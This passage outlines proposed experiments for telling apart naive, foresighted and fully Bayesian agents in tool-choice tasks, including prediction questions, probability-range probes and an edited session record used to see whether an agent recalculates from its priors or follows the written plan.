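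Naive and foresighted agents also give the same answers, because the question about the script asks what they would commit to. In separate sessions, the experimenter could ask the agent to predict which tool it will use if it gets to choose again. In task 1, a naive agent with full Bayesian updating predicts tool B, while a foresighted one correctly predicts tool A. The experimenter could also make the check optional, since the foresighted agent would rather skip it and use tool B.

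The experimenter could test whether an agent relies on outdated odds by telling it that format B's probability lies between 0.16 and 0.5, and offering a sure payoff of 3.6 after "not intact" as an alternative to the tools. A full Bayesian agent now values tool A at about 3.9 and uses it. A model that still gives format A its original probability of 0.32 values tool A at 3.2 and takes the sure payoff.

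If the agent keeps its plan, its choices alone don't show why. It might count the ruled-out branch, obey its written instruction or follow a policy learned in training. The experimenter could edit the record of a task 2 session so that the agent appears to have planned on tool B. An agent that recalculates from its original priors would still use tool A, whereas one that follows the text would use tool B. If the agent does neither consistently, its apparent plan-keeping may depend on the wording of the prompt.
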